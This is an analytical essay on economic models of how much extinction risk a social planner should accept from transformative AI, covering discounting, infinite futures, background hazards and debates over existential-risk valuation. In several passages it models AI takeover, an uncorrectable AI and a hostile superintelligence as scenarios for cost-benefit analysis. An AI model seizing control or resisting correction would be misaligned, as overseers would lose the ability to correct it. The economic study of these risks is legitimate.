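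Whether a given death toll is as bad as the same percentage chance of extinction also depends on births. Jones acknowledges in his conclusion that the planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction, and that many people feel extinction is worse. With a constant birth rate per head, the two are equivalent even over the very long run, because a population that loses a tenth of its members has a tenth fewer descendants in every later generation. But if the number of births is fixed, and a disaster kills one person in ten at every age, new births replace the loss within a lifetime. If people live 100 years, the average loss from these deaths is five years per person. The expected loss from a 10% chance of extinction is 100 years per person over an undiscounted millennium, 20 times as much (own calculation). The welfare sum itself is therefore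 a reason to consider extinction worse, provided that the population can recover from the deaths.

### A separate discount rate for future generations

The 91% figure comes from the 2023 working paper, and Jones does not repeat it in his later summaries. In slides from July 2025, he puts the tolerable risk for halving mortality at about 25%, even at a curvature of 3, and adds that this holds "even if the social discount rate falls to zero". Jones (2025) repeats both the figure and the remark in an October lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

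A change in the model explains the difference. In the revised version, as Houlden describes it, the planner first calculates each person's lifetime welfare, using the rate at which people discount their own later years plus their yearly chance of dying. The planner then adds up the generations by date of birth, using a separate social discount rate. Someone using the model can therefore care equally about people born now and people born in a thousand years without assuming that individuals care as much about their own old age as about the present.

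Houlden gives an example in which people discount their own future at 1% a year and AI halves a death rate of 1%. A constant stream of welfare over a lifetime is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years without AI and 1/0.015 = 66.7 with it. AI therefore makes each life a third more valuable, and the tolerable risk is 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%. If people did not discount their own future, a life would be worth 100 years without AI and 200 with it, and the tolerable risk would be 50%, the same as in Jones's check with a fixed number of births (own calculation).

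In this version, an end date barely changes the tolerable risk, as long as the number of births is the same with and without the AI. Suppose the singularity happens at γ = 2, every generation has equal weight, and the whole lives of everyone born before the cut-off count. The tolerable risk is then 27.3% for people born in the next century, 25.3% for people born in the next millennium, and 25% with no end date (own calculations, leaving out people already alive). It falls slightly because later generations would have been rich without AI, so they gain less from extra consumption. The benefit of a longer life is the same for every generation, so adding more generations doesn't change its share of the total.

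## Futures whose value has no limit

Jones kept ρ − b at −0.45% because the future with AI would have had infinite total value at −0.5%. Every model that counts an endless future has such a limit. Beyond it, the formula 1 − W₀/W₁ stops working, and the planner needs another way to compare the futures with and without AI.

### When the sum is finite

An endless welfare sum has a finite total only if discounting outpaces the growth of utility. When consumption grows at a steady rate g, the power 1 − γ in the utility function turns it into a term that grows at (1 − γ)g a year. The discount factor shrinks at r a year. The total is therefore finite only if

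r > (1 − γ) · g

If γ is 0.7 and consumption grows by 1.75% a year, utility eventually grows by about 0.525% a year, and any discount rate above that gives a finite total. If consumption grows by 30% a year, utility grows by 9% a year, and the discount rate has to be higher than that. With γ = 1, utility rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, so any discount rate above zero is enough. Any positive rate is also enough when γ is above 1, because utility then has a ceiling.

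Population growth makes the condition harder to meet, because births lower r. In a study of optimal growth, Koopmans (1965), in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, found that he could treat all generations equally only if he measured welfare per head, and that he had to discount if he weighted welfare by the size of an endlessly growing population. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, examines what Koopmans called the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". If every member of a growing population has equal weight, it can always be better to postpone consumption until there are more people to enjoy it, so the right time to consume never arrives.

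### Extinction at a known date

Growiec and Prettner assume that growth takes off only if AI takes over the main decisions in the economy, because human decision-makers would slow it down. They measure consumption in multiples of subsistence and use the utility function u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ). With g₀ for growth without a takeover and g₁ for growth after one, they value three futures:

- No takeover: W₀ = ∫ e^(−rt) · u(c₀e^(g₀t)) dt, from 0 to infinity
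- A takeover by an AI that permanently serves human welfare: W_A = ∫ e^(−rt) · u(c₀e^(g₁t)) dt, from 0 to infinity
- A takeover followed by certain extinction after T years: W_B = ∫ e^(−rt) · u(c₀e^(g₁t)) dt, from 0 to T

They then look for the T at which W_B equals W₀. A planner would accept the AI, knowing that it will kill everyone, if extinction comes later than that. With AI growth of 30%, the dates in years are:

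| Curvature γ | r = 5% | r = 3% | r = 1% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 | 20 | 36 | "No TAI" |
| 1 | 30 | 42 | 85 | 267 |
| 1.5 | 118 | 196 | 613 | 3,567 |
| 2 | 225 | 379 | 1,186 | 6,551 |

Growiec and Prettner also ask what chance of immediate extinction the planner would accept if the AI is otherwise safe:

| Curvature γ | r = 5% | r = 3% | r = 1% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
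| 0.7 | "TAI" | "TAI" | "TAI" | "Not defined" |
| 1 | 34% | 45% | 69% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 0.0013% | 0.0012% | 0.0007% | 0.0002% |

Growiec and Prettner's preferred case is γ = 1.5 with a 3% discount rate. The tolerable risk in that case is 0.28%, which appears as the fraction 0.0028 in their table and as the correct percentage in their discussion of the results. The paper misprints it once as 0.0028%.

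For γ above 1, the date T and the tolerable one-off risk are almost the same result in two forms. When utility is close to its ceiling, the years after T account for about e^(−rT) of an endless future's value, and the planner is indifferent when that share equals the one-off risk they would accept. At a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 is worth 0.28% of the whole (own calculation). This is why the date is so sensitive to the discount rate, so that lowering the rate from 5% to 0.2% divides the tolerable risk by about 3.5 but multiplies T by 30.

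Both results also depend on the constant in the utility function, which sets the utility of people today at 99.5% of its upper limit when γ is 1.5. If the constant is instead set to match Jones's value of life, the same planner would accept a 16% chance of immediate extinction, or certain extinction after 63 years (own calculations).

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. This is true in their table for log utility, where faster growth keeps adding to welfare forever, but mostly false at γ = 1.5. In that case, the tolerable risk peaks at a discount rate of about 3.6% (own calculation) and then falls as the planner becomes more patient, because distant generations would be close to the ceiling on welfare even without AI.

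The planner accepts a higher risk of extinction when the danger is delayed. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that starts out with good goals but that nobody can correct when circumstances change, and suppose that this kills everyone after 50 years. In their preferred case, which also includes a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would accept a 1.2% chance of delayed extinction. At a 3% discount rate, a loss 50 years away counts only 22% as much as the same loss today, which accounts for the whole difference from the 0.28% accepted for immediate extinction (own calculation).

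### The cells without a number

TAI stands for transformative AI, which Growiec and Prettner define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The three labels in the γ = 0.7 rows come from infinite totals:

- "No TAI" means that the future without a takeover has infinite value, while a future that ends at a fixed date has finite value. The planner refuses the AI even if extinction is a billion years away.
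- "TAI" means that only the future with AI has infinite value. Any chance of survival multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so the planner accepts a 99.9999% chance of immediate extinction.
- "Not defined" means that both futures have infinite value, so the formula gives no answer.

In these cases, the infinite value settles the planner's choice without any weighing of gains and losses. With γ = 0.7, the future without a takeover has a finite value at a discount rate of 0.53% and an infinite one at 0.52%. At the higher rate, the planner would accept certain extinction after 88 years in exchange for 30% growth, but at the lower rate the planner would refuse however long extinction was delayed (own calculations). The advice reverses over a difference of 0.01 percentage points, and nobody could defend a discount rate that precisely.

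If the future has an end date, the gains from AI can again be weighed against the risk of extinction. In the "TAI" result for 5% growth and a 1% discount rate, the tolerable risk of immediate extinction is 39% over a century, 92% over 500 years and 99.3% over a millennium. It reaches 100% only with no end date. The "no TAI" result also depends on the distant future. At a discount rate of 0.2%, a world without AI would need about 1,700 years to accumulate as much welfare as a world that grows by 30% a year and ends after a century (own calculations).

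One of the labels is wrong. Growiec and Prettner also model an AI that brings a yearly extinction hazard, which rises with consumption towards a maximum. For γ = 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.2%, they label the case "no TAI" because the future without AI has infinite value. But with 30% growth, the future with AI also has infinite value if the maximum hazard is below 8.8% a year, so the comparison is undefined (own calculation).

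Totals that are finite but enormous can also lead to strange advice. With log utility, 30% growth and a discount rate of 0.2%, the planner accepts an 88% chance of extinction to get the AI. Growiec and Prettner calculate that the same planner would give up all but a ten-millionth of consumption, every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction from the AI. This would leave people below subsistence for about the first 18 years (own calculation), which the formula doesn't account for.

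### Ramsey's shortfall from bliss

Economists had to compare infinite totals long before AI. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save if it lasts forever. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and refused to do it, so total enjoyment was infinite on any reasonable saving path.

His solution was to add up what people lack instead of what they have. He defined Bliss as the highest rate of enjoyment that a society can reach or approach, and looked for the path with the smallest total shortfall from it:

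∫ (B − U(t)) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

If enjoyment approaches Bliss fast enough, the total shortfall from Bliss is finite even though total enjoyment isn't. Ramsey concluded that any path that approaches Bliss is "infinitely more desirable" than one that doesn't. Among those that do, the best is the one where the amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, equals the present shortfall from Bliss.

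In Ramsey's example, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. If it spends the other £200, its utility is 3, compared with 8 at Bliss, and an extra pound of spending would add 1/60. Multiplying 1/60 by the £300 saved gives 5, the difference between 8 and 3. Ramsey acknowledged that this is far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

Ramsey's method requires utility to have a limit. He dismissed the alternative because he thought economic causes alone could never produce more than a certain finite rate of enjoyment. On that view, the world described in the γ = 0.7 rows is impossible.

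Under this method, a planner should refuse any one-off extinction risk, however small. In Jones's model with γ = 2, Bliss is 7 units a year. People's total shortfall over all time is 50 units without AI and zero if they survive a singularity. But if everyone dies, the shortfall is 7 units a year forever, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction makes the expected shortfall infinite (own calculation).

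Ramsey assumed that the nation in his model would last forever and that no misfortune would sweep away its savings. He called the possibility of wars and earthquakes the most serious factor he had neglected.

### Overtaking

Ramsey's method fails if no available path approaches Bliss, because every shortfall is then infinite. In 1965, the economists Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker each proposed a more general test, the overtaking criterion. Under this criterion, one path is better than another if its running total of welfare stays higher from some date onwards.

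Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, illustrates the criterion with two streams of welfare. The first gives 0.2 in the first year and then alternates between 0 and 0.1. The second alternates between 0 and 0.1 from the start. Both have infinite totals, and each is higher in alternate years. But the running total of the first stream is always ahead by at least 0.1, so the first stream is better by this criterion.

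Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, state a version for risky choices, which compares running totals of expected welfare. For an AI with a one-off extinction risk δ, the AI's lead over the safe path at date H is

[W₁(H) − W₀(H)] − δ · W₁(H)

The bracket is the benefit of AI to the people who survive, and the last term is the expected loss. As with the break-even horizon, the benefit levels off if people would approach the ceiling on utility even without AI, while the loss keeps growing. However small δ is, the loss eventually exceeds the benefit and stays above it. The overtaking criterion therefore rejects any positive risk, as Ramsey's method does (own derivation).

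Unlike Ramsey's method, overtaking also works when utility has no ceiling. With no discounting, and growth of 1.75% without AI and 30% with it, the tolerable risk depends on γ as follows (own calculations):

| Curvature γ | Largest one-off extinction risk that passes the overtaking test |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Any risk short of certainty |
| Exactly 1 | 94% |
| Above 1 | None |

With log utility, both running totals eventually grow in proportion to the growth rate, so the ratio between them settles at 1.75 to 30. With γ below 1, the total for the AI path grows exponentially faster and overtakes the total for the safe path, however small the chance of survival. The same reasoning gives values for the cells that Growiec and Prettner mark "not defined". At γ = 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.2%, an AI that raises growth to 5% justifies a 43% risk over a century and a 99.98% risk over a millennium,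 so under the overtaking criterion the planner would accept any risk short of certainty (own calculations).

### Why impatience enters

Although overtaking can rank infinite futures without discounting, one reason economists still discount is a series of mathematical results that began with *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960). Koopmans showed that a few simple assumptions about preferences over an endless future imply some impatience.

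Lauwers sets out a later version of the theorem. It assumes that the planner can rank all possible futures, and that small changes to a future never cause a jump in its ranking. What happens in the first year must sometimes matter, and making every year at least as good must never make a future worse. The planner must also judge trade-offs between some years regardless of what happens in the others, and rank futures in the same way if everything happens a year later. A planner who accepts all of these assumptions has to rank futures by their total discounted utility, with a discount rate above zero.

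Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, examined the same conflict starting from equal treatment, the condition that swapping the welfare of two generations makes a future neither better nor worse. A second condition is that improving one generation's welfare without harming any other always makes the future better. According to Lauwers, Diamond showed that no complete ranking can meet both conditions and also avoid sudden jumps when welfare changes only slightly.

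The jump can be explained with a simple case in which one generation gives up one unit of welfare so that every later generation gains a tiny amount ε. Under overtaking, the sacrifice is worthwhile for any ε above zero, because the gains eventually add up to more than one unit, but it isn't worthwhile if ε is exactly zero. There is no such jump for a planner who discounts at 1% a year, who agrees to the sacrifice only if ε is above about 0.01 (own calculation). The extinction gamble has the same structure, with a tiny probability in place of a tiny gain.

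Without the ban on jumps, a complete ranking that respects equal treatment and every improvement exists, but Lauwers and the economist William Zame separately proved that nobody can write one down explicitly. Overtaking avoids this problem by leaving some pairs of futures unranked, such as two whose running totals keep overtaking each other.

These theorems don't show that discounting future generations is right. Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that Koopmans was studying the impatience of a single consumer, and that Diamond has since argued against using such results to settle how much future generations matter. A similar distinction may explain an inconsistency between Ramsey's 1928 paper and a talk he gave to a private Cambridge society. In the talk, he said of the eventual death of everything that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia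 of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorse a suggestion by the economist Ken-Ichi Akao that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and a social one in the paper.

Koopmans preferred, on ethical grounds, to treat generations equally. He nevertheless defended discounting in his Nobel lecture, arguing that it only denies distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption, while sparing people today a large sacrifice. He called this "perhaps a pity, but not a sin", as quoted by Lauwers. The defence fits a choice about saving better than a choice about extinction, which would prevent distant generations from existing rather than make them slightly poorer.

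### Should the planner refuse every risk?

The case for accepting the verdict starts with the fact that the planner gives up little. In Jones's model with γ = 2, even a singularity is worth only about seven years of life per person. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, without discounting, the benefit of 30% growth over all time is worth about half a year (own calculation). If everybody counts equally no matter when they live, it is hard to see why anyone should risk an endless future for gains this small.

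Without discounting, the tolerable risk for the singularity keeps falling as the horizon grows, and refusing all risk at an infinite horizon is the limit of that decline.

Discounting also has repugnant implications. Lauwers describes a society that can live modestly from a forest forever, with a utility of 0.25 a year. Or it can live on 0.1 a year while the forest grows, then on 1 a year for the same number of years while it cuts the forest down, and then on nothing. A planner who discounts prefers to destroy the forest, even at very low discount rates, provided that each phase is long enough. At 1% a year, the best plan is about 80 lean years, 80 rich years and then nothing (own calculation). The planner who accepts certain extinction in 196 years makes the same kind of choice.

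One objection to the verdict is the sacrifices it would require. The same planner would put everyone through a thousand years of lives no better than death to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion. The expected benefit would take about a trillion years to make up for that sacrifice (own calculation). The economist Kenneth Arrow objected to Ramsey's approach for a similar reason, arguing in a passage that Chichilnisky and colleagues quote that it would be wrong to make any generation save an excessive share of its income. Koopmans thought it could be reasonable to choose between ethical principles by their results, and the planner's principle does badly by that standard.

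The result also depends on how much people would value levels of wealth that nobody has experienced. The planner accepts a 94% risk at γ = 1 but no risk at γ = 1.01, and no study of behaviour could distinguish the two values. The two values hardly differ over any period that people can imagine. At γ = 1.01 in Growiec and Prettner's calibration, the safe path takes about 480,000 years to overtake the path with an AI that carries a 1% extinction risk (own calculation). If AI permanently raised the ceiling on utility, even slightly, some risk would become acceptable again.

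These objections are good reasons not to take "any positive risk" literally. They are weaker reasons to accept a risk of 1% or more when γ is 2, because the planner already refuses such a risk over a horizon of a thousand years. The least realistic assumption is that humanity would otherwise survive forever. Chichilnisky and colleagues show that if utility is bounded and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, expected total welfare is finite even when everyone counts equally. In a population of constant size, a small yearly chance of extinction from other causes would be enough to make that number finite, and the planner would then tolerate some risk.

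## Later catastrophes as a limit on the future

Even a planner who gives every generation equal weight has a reason to count distant years for less, because some other catastrophe may kill everyone before then. A model can therefore use the chance of a later extinction in place of a fixed evaluation horizon.

### A hazard in place of an end date

Suppose that the population is constant, the planner has no pure time preference, and humanity faces a yearly extinction hazard M from causes unrelated to the AI. The effective discount rate is M. The discounted number of years is 1/M, which is also the expected length of the future. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, that length is 1,000 years.

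Growiec and Prettner show in *The Paradox of Doom* that if everyone knew when humanity would end, people would discount the years before that date only for their own mortality. If the date is unknown, the hazard of extinction also raises the discount rate slightly in every year. A hazard of 0.1% a year gives humanity an expected 1,000 years, with a 37% chance of lasting longer than that and a 5% chance of lasting more than 3,000 years (own calculations).

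The two approaches still give similar advice about AI. For the instant singularity in Jones's model with γ = 2, a hazard of 0.1% a year has about the same effect as a 1,000-year cut-off. Other hazards give very different answers (own calculations):

| Yearly extinction hazard from other causes | Expected future | Tolerable risk for a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 4.8% |
| 0.22% (20% a century) | 448 years | 1.4% |
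| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.68% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.07% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 870,000 years | 0.0008% |

The last row shows the likely upper limit on the extinction hazard from nature alone. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) that this hazard is below 1 in 870,000 a year. The estimate is based on the long-run record of large natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species typically survive. Asteroids and supervolcanoes therefore barely limit the future. If the future is short, the cause will be something people do, and there is no comparable record for estimating that risk.

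Oddly, the table also implies that a planner who thinks the rest of the future is more dangerous should accept a larger AI risk, because there is less future to lose.

### What a century of safety is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad examined what the same effect implies for the value of reducing extinction risk. People who think the risk is very high often also think that reducing it has astronomical value. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that these beliefs are in tension.

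His starting point is a model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value v, and each carries the same probability q of extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the value of the future is

v · [(1−q) + (1−q)² + (1−q)³ + …] = v · (1−q)/q

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves every later century as dangerous as before. The chance of getting through this century rises by f · q. Those who get through can expect 1/q centuries, including the one they have just survived. Multiply the two, and q cancels:

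f · q × v/q = f · v

Halving this century's risk from 20% adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival. The future is then five centuries long, so the gain is 10% of that, or half a century. Halving a 2% risk adds only one percentage point, but the future is then 50 centuries long, so the gain is again half a century. Even removing this century's risk would add just one century.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model that might restore an astronomical value:

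- **Equal absolute reductions.** A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 50 years if the risk is 0.2% a century, but only six months if it is 20% (own calculations from Thorstad's formula).
- **A future that keeps improving.** If the nth century from now is n times as valuable as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 50 present centuries at a risk of 0.2%, but only half a century at 20%. If value grows with the square of n, the gains are 49,950 and 4.5 centuries.
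- **Permanent reductions.** Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century, forever, adds five-ninths of a century when the risk is 20%. A 90% cut adds 45 centuries, but Thorstad doubts that anything people do today could lower the risk millions of years from now.

In Jones's model with γ = 2, flow utility can rise only from 6 to 7, so almost all the extra value in the growth case would have to come from a larger population.

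### If the danger passes

Reducing risk this century is worth far more if the danger is temporary. Many people who worry about extinction believe in a time of perils, a limited period of high risk followed by lasting safety. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century. Halving this century's risk still adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, but survivors can expect 1,000 centuries instead of five. The gain is 100 centuries, 200 times as much as before.

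For a time of perils that lasts N centuries, Thorstad's formula for the gain is

f · v · [1 − (1−q)^N] + f · q · (1−q)^(N−1) · V_safe

where V_safe is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The first term can never exceed one century. The second can be enormous, but it shrinks by a fifth with each additional century at a 20% risk. The table shows how many centuries are gained by halving this century's risk (own calculations from the formula):

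| Risk per century after the perils | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 41 | 14 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 800 | 410 | 135 | 15 | 0.5 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for the weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

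Thorstad thinks that the usual reasons for expecting lasting safety are weak. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. He argues that even if all countries acted as one, they would care at most about 20 times as much about extinction, because several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts the natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that could take over the Earth.

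Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself might end the time of perils by bringing civilization under the control of a single system able to manage every other danger. This argument matters most for cost-benefit models of AI, because the hazard would then fall only if the planner adopted the AI. Suppose flow utility stays constant, the risk from other causes is 20% a century, and a successful AI would divide the yearly hazard by ten. A planner who counts all future years should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 90% to adopt the AI. The limit is 9% if the planner counts only the next century (own calculations).

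### Rich enough to be safe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect a time of perils. They begin with what long-run survival requires. If M(t) is the hazard in year t, the chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is

e^(−∫M(t)dt), from t = 0 to infinity

The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the sum of all future hazards is finite. Any constant hazard, however small, makes eventual extinction certain. So does a hazard that falls in proportion to 1/t, because its sum is infinite even though it approaches zero. A hazard that starts at 0.2% a year and falls by 1% of its value each year adds up to 0.2, which leaves an 82% chance of surviving forever (own calculations).

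In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. A society that stops developing stays at a dangerous level forever, so a catastrophe is certain. Faster development reduces the time spent at each level. In the example above, moving through the same levels twice as fast would halve the summed hazard and raise the chance of survival from 82% to 90% (own calculation).

This gives no reason to think that advanced technology will be safe, so they add a planner who can buy safety. Technology A sets the highest possible level of consumption, and society consumes a fraction x of it. The hazard is proportional to

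A^α · x^β, with β greater than α, and both above zero

More advanced technology is more dangerous, but restraint reduces the danger. If α = 1, β = 2 and technology doubles, a society that cuts x by 40% still consumes 20% more than before, and the hazard falls by 28% (own calculation).

Whether the planner chooses this much restraint depends on the curvature of utility. As people get richer, giving up some consumption reduces their welfare less, while they would lose more in an extinction. Early on, the planner accepts dangerous technologies because people badly need the extra consumption, but later spends more and more on safety. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, which some have found in pollution.

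For γ above 1 and a planner who discounts the future, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to A^(−k), where

k = (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

With the same α and β and technology growing by 2% a year, the hazard halves about every 104 years if γ = 2, but about every 7,000 years if γ = 1.01 (own derivation and calculations). The curvature of utility, which determines how much people gain from AI, therefore also affects how long they can expect to survive.

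### The answer to Thorstad

Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he was responding to Aschenbrenner's earlier model, in which total consumption drives the risk. He objects that the main dangers, such as hostile AI and engineered diseases, come from technology rather than consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people had mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it strongly, but they believe their newer model withstands his criticism. They are right about this, because the hazard in the newer model rises directly with technology.

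Two of Thorstad's other objections are harder to meet. The model has a single planner, but safety is a global public good. A country that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit, so each would rather let others pay. The model also assumes society can always buy more safety by consuming less. Thorstad's counterexample is technology for deflecting asteroids, which could also steer them towards the Earth. Ord and others think developing it would increase the danger.

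Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can be more dangerous if policy is bad enough. In one of their examples, faster growth is fatal even though the world would otherwise become safer. The hazard equals technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls with the square of time, whatever anyone does. If technology grows slowly enough, the total hazard over time is finite. If it grows faster than in proportion to time, the total is infinite and extinction is certain. In their model, speeding everything up together reduces risk, but speeding up dangerous technologies alone can increase it.

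In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may well be high. They criticize earlier work for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. Jones's simple model makes this assumption, since all danger ends when the planner switches the AI off.

How far this supports faster AI development depends on where the danger comes from. State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous technology exists, while transition risk comes from developing it. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that running the same dangerous experiments sooner does not change the total risk. If running many experiments at once makes each more dangerous, faster growth raises transition risk. 2PM nevertheless concludes that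 slowing down usually makes a catastrophe more likely, which is a stronger claim than the passage supports.

A delay can also reduce transition risk if people use it for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that devotes all its computing power to safety research for a while, then follows its original schedule for developing new models from a later start. In this scenario, the delay reduces the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 8%. The size of the reduction depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which Gan says nobody has measured.

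Growiec and Prettner are less optimistic about wealth. In their model, the yearly AI hazard never falls after consumption has raised it, so the hazard summed over all years is infinite and extinction is certain to happen eventually.

### Alleged mistakes in counting future lives

In a second paper on the subject, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that published estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk are often many orders of magnitude too high.

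Thorstad first criticizes a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the Earth can support 10^16 more lives over the next billion years, reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save an expected 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that the calculation treats the total risk over a billion years as something people can reduce today. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk could be no more than about two in a million per century (own calculation; Thorstad's figure is slightly lower). Estimates for the present century are often 15% to 20%, about 100,000 times higher.

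The second alleged mistake is to ignore background risk, the chance that something else kills everyone later. Thorstad's example is a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. With their highest estimates of biological risk, the programme costs between 13 and 50 cents per year of life saved (my calculation from their inputs). If humanity faces a total extinction risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If we also assume that the programme reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

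He also argues that such estimates neglect how the population will change. Standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below one billion. A population decline of 0.5% a year has the same effect on the welfare sum as an extinction hazard of 0.5% a year, because both raise the effective discount rate by that amount.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of Thorstad's arithmetic but not the conclusion. It supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that people who avoid one catastrophe will survive long enough to achieve it. Together these make reducing extinction risk 100 times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed, but that makes little difference if the future could be vast enough.

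One commenter replied that the case for reducing risk then depends on a technology powerful enough to eliminate all other dangers. That is a much stronger assumption than the original claim that extinction would be a great loss. But the post identifies a weakness in Thorstad's calculations, which apply a 20% risk to every century even though nobody can be certain that the risk will stay that high.

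### When the hazard is uncertain

Suppose a planner thinks it equally likely that the hazard is 1% a year or 0.01% a year, and that whichever is correct will stay the same forever. The average hazard is 0.505%, which would give an expected future of 198 years. But the correct way to calculate the expected future is to average the two possible lengths:

½ × 100 + ½ × 10,000 = 5,050 years

Averaging the hazards first underestimates the future by a factor of 25, because it assumes humanity faces a moderate danger every year when it faces either a severe danger or a slight one.

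Each year that humanity survives is also evidence that the hazard is low. If humanity survives 100 years, the planner's estimate of the hazard should fall from 0.505% to 0.28%. After 500 years, the estimate should be 0.017%, because humanity would probably not have survived that long under the higher hazard (own calculations). A planner who is uncertain about a constant hazard should therefore discount the future as if the hazard fell over time.

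The uncertainty also changes how much AI risk is acceptable. For the singularity with γ = 2, a planner who used the average hazard would accept a 2.9% chance of extinction. The correct figure is 0.12%, close to the 0.07% that applies if the low hazard is certain. Even if the planner gives the low hazard only a 10% probability, the tolerable risk is 0.46%, about a tenth of what it would be if the hazard were certain to be 1% (own calculations).

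The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* applies this reasoning to the Stern Review's yearly hazard of 0.1%. That rate implies a 90% chance of surviving a century, which the post treats as plausible, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which it treats as far too low. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If yearly hazards of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the expected future is 5,500 years, compared with 1,000 on Stern's figure alone (own calculation).

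The post also argues that treating AI as a permanent yearly hazard exaggerates the long-run danger. If superintelligent AI is impossible, it will never kill anyone. If it is possible and humanity survives its arrival, the danger may be over. The post's estimate of a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival is a guess, but it has a large effect on the answer.

A few low-hazard possibilities can thus account for nearly all of the expected future. In the example with even odds, 99% of the 5,050 years come from the possibility that the hazard is 0.01%. If the planner gives any probability to a hazard of zero, the expected future is infinite, and the problems of comparing infinite futures return. An end date keeps the expected future finite. If only the next 1,000 years count, it falls to 526 years (own calculation), and the unlikely possibility of a very long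 future no longer dominates the decision.

### Does admitting the danger weaken the case for preventing it?

If extinction risk shortens the expected future, then people who learn that the risk is higher have less reason to invest in that future. They become more impatient and less willing to spend money on preventing extinction, which makes it more likely still. Growiec and Prettner call this the paradox of doom. The effect depends on the risk people believe they face, which may be very different from the real one.

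Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe that a particular measure will lower the hazard, they can approve it and become more patient again at the same time. Since prevention is supposed to lower the hazard, this exception could cover most of the cases where the paradox matters.

To test it, suppose the hazard from other causes is 0.1% a year and people learn of a new danger that adds to it. The table shows how the value of four investments depends on the size of the new danger, with flow utility constant and no pure time preference (own calculations):

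| Investment | New danger of 0.01% a year | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benefit that arrives in 100 years, as a share of its value today | 90% | 82% | 33% |
| Halving the new danger for one year | 17 days | 91 days | 166 days |
| Halving the new danger permanently | 43 years | 167 years | 76 years |
| Removing the new danger permanently | 91 years | 500 years | 909 years |

The paradox holds for the benefit in 100 years. If people learn that AI could kill everyone within decades, a sea wall needed in a century is worth less to them. But the larger the new danger is, the more removing it is worth, because removing it both prevents extinction and restores the prospect of a long future.

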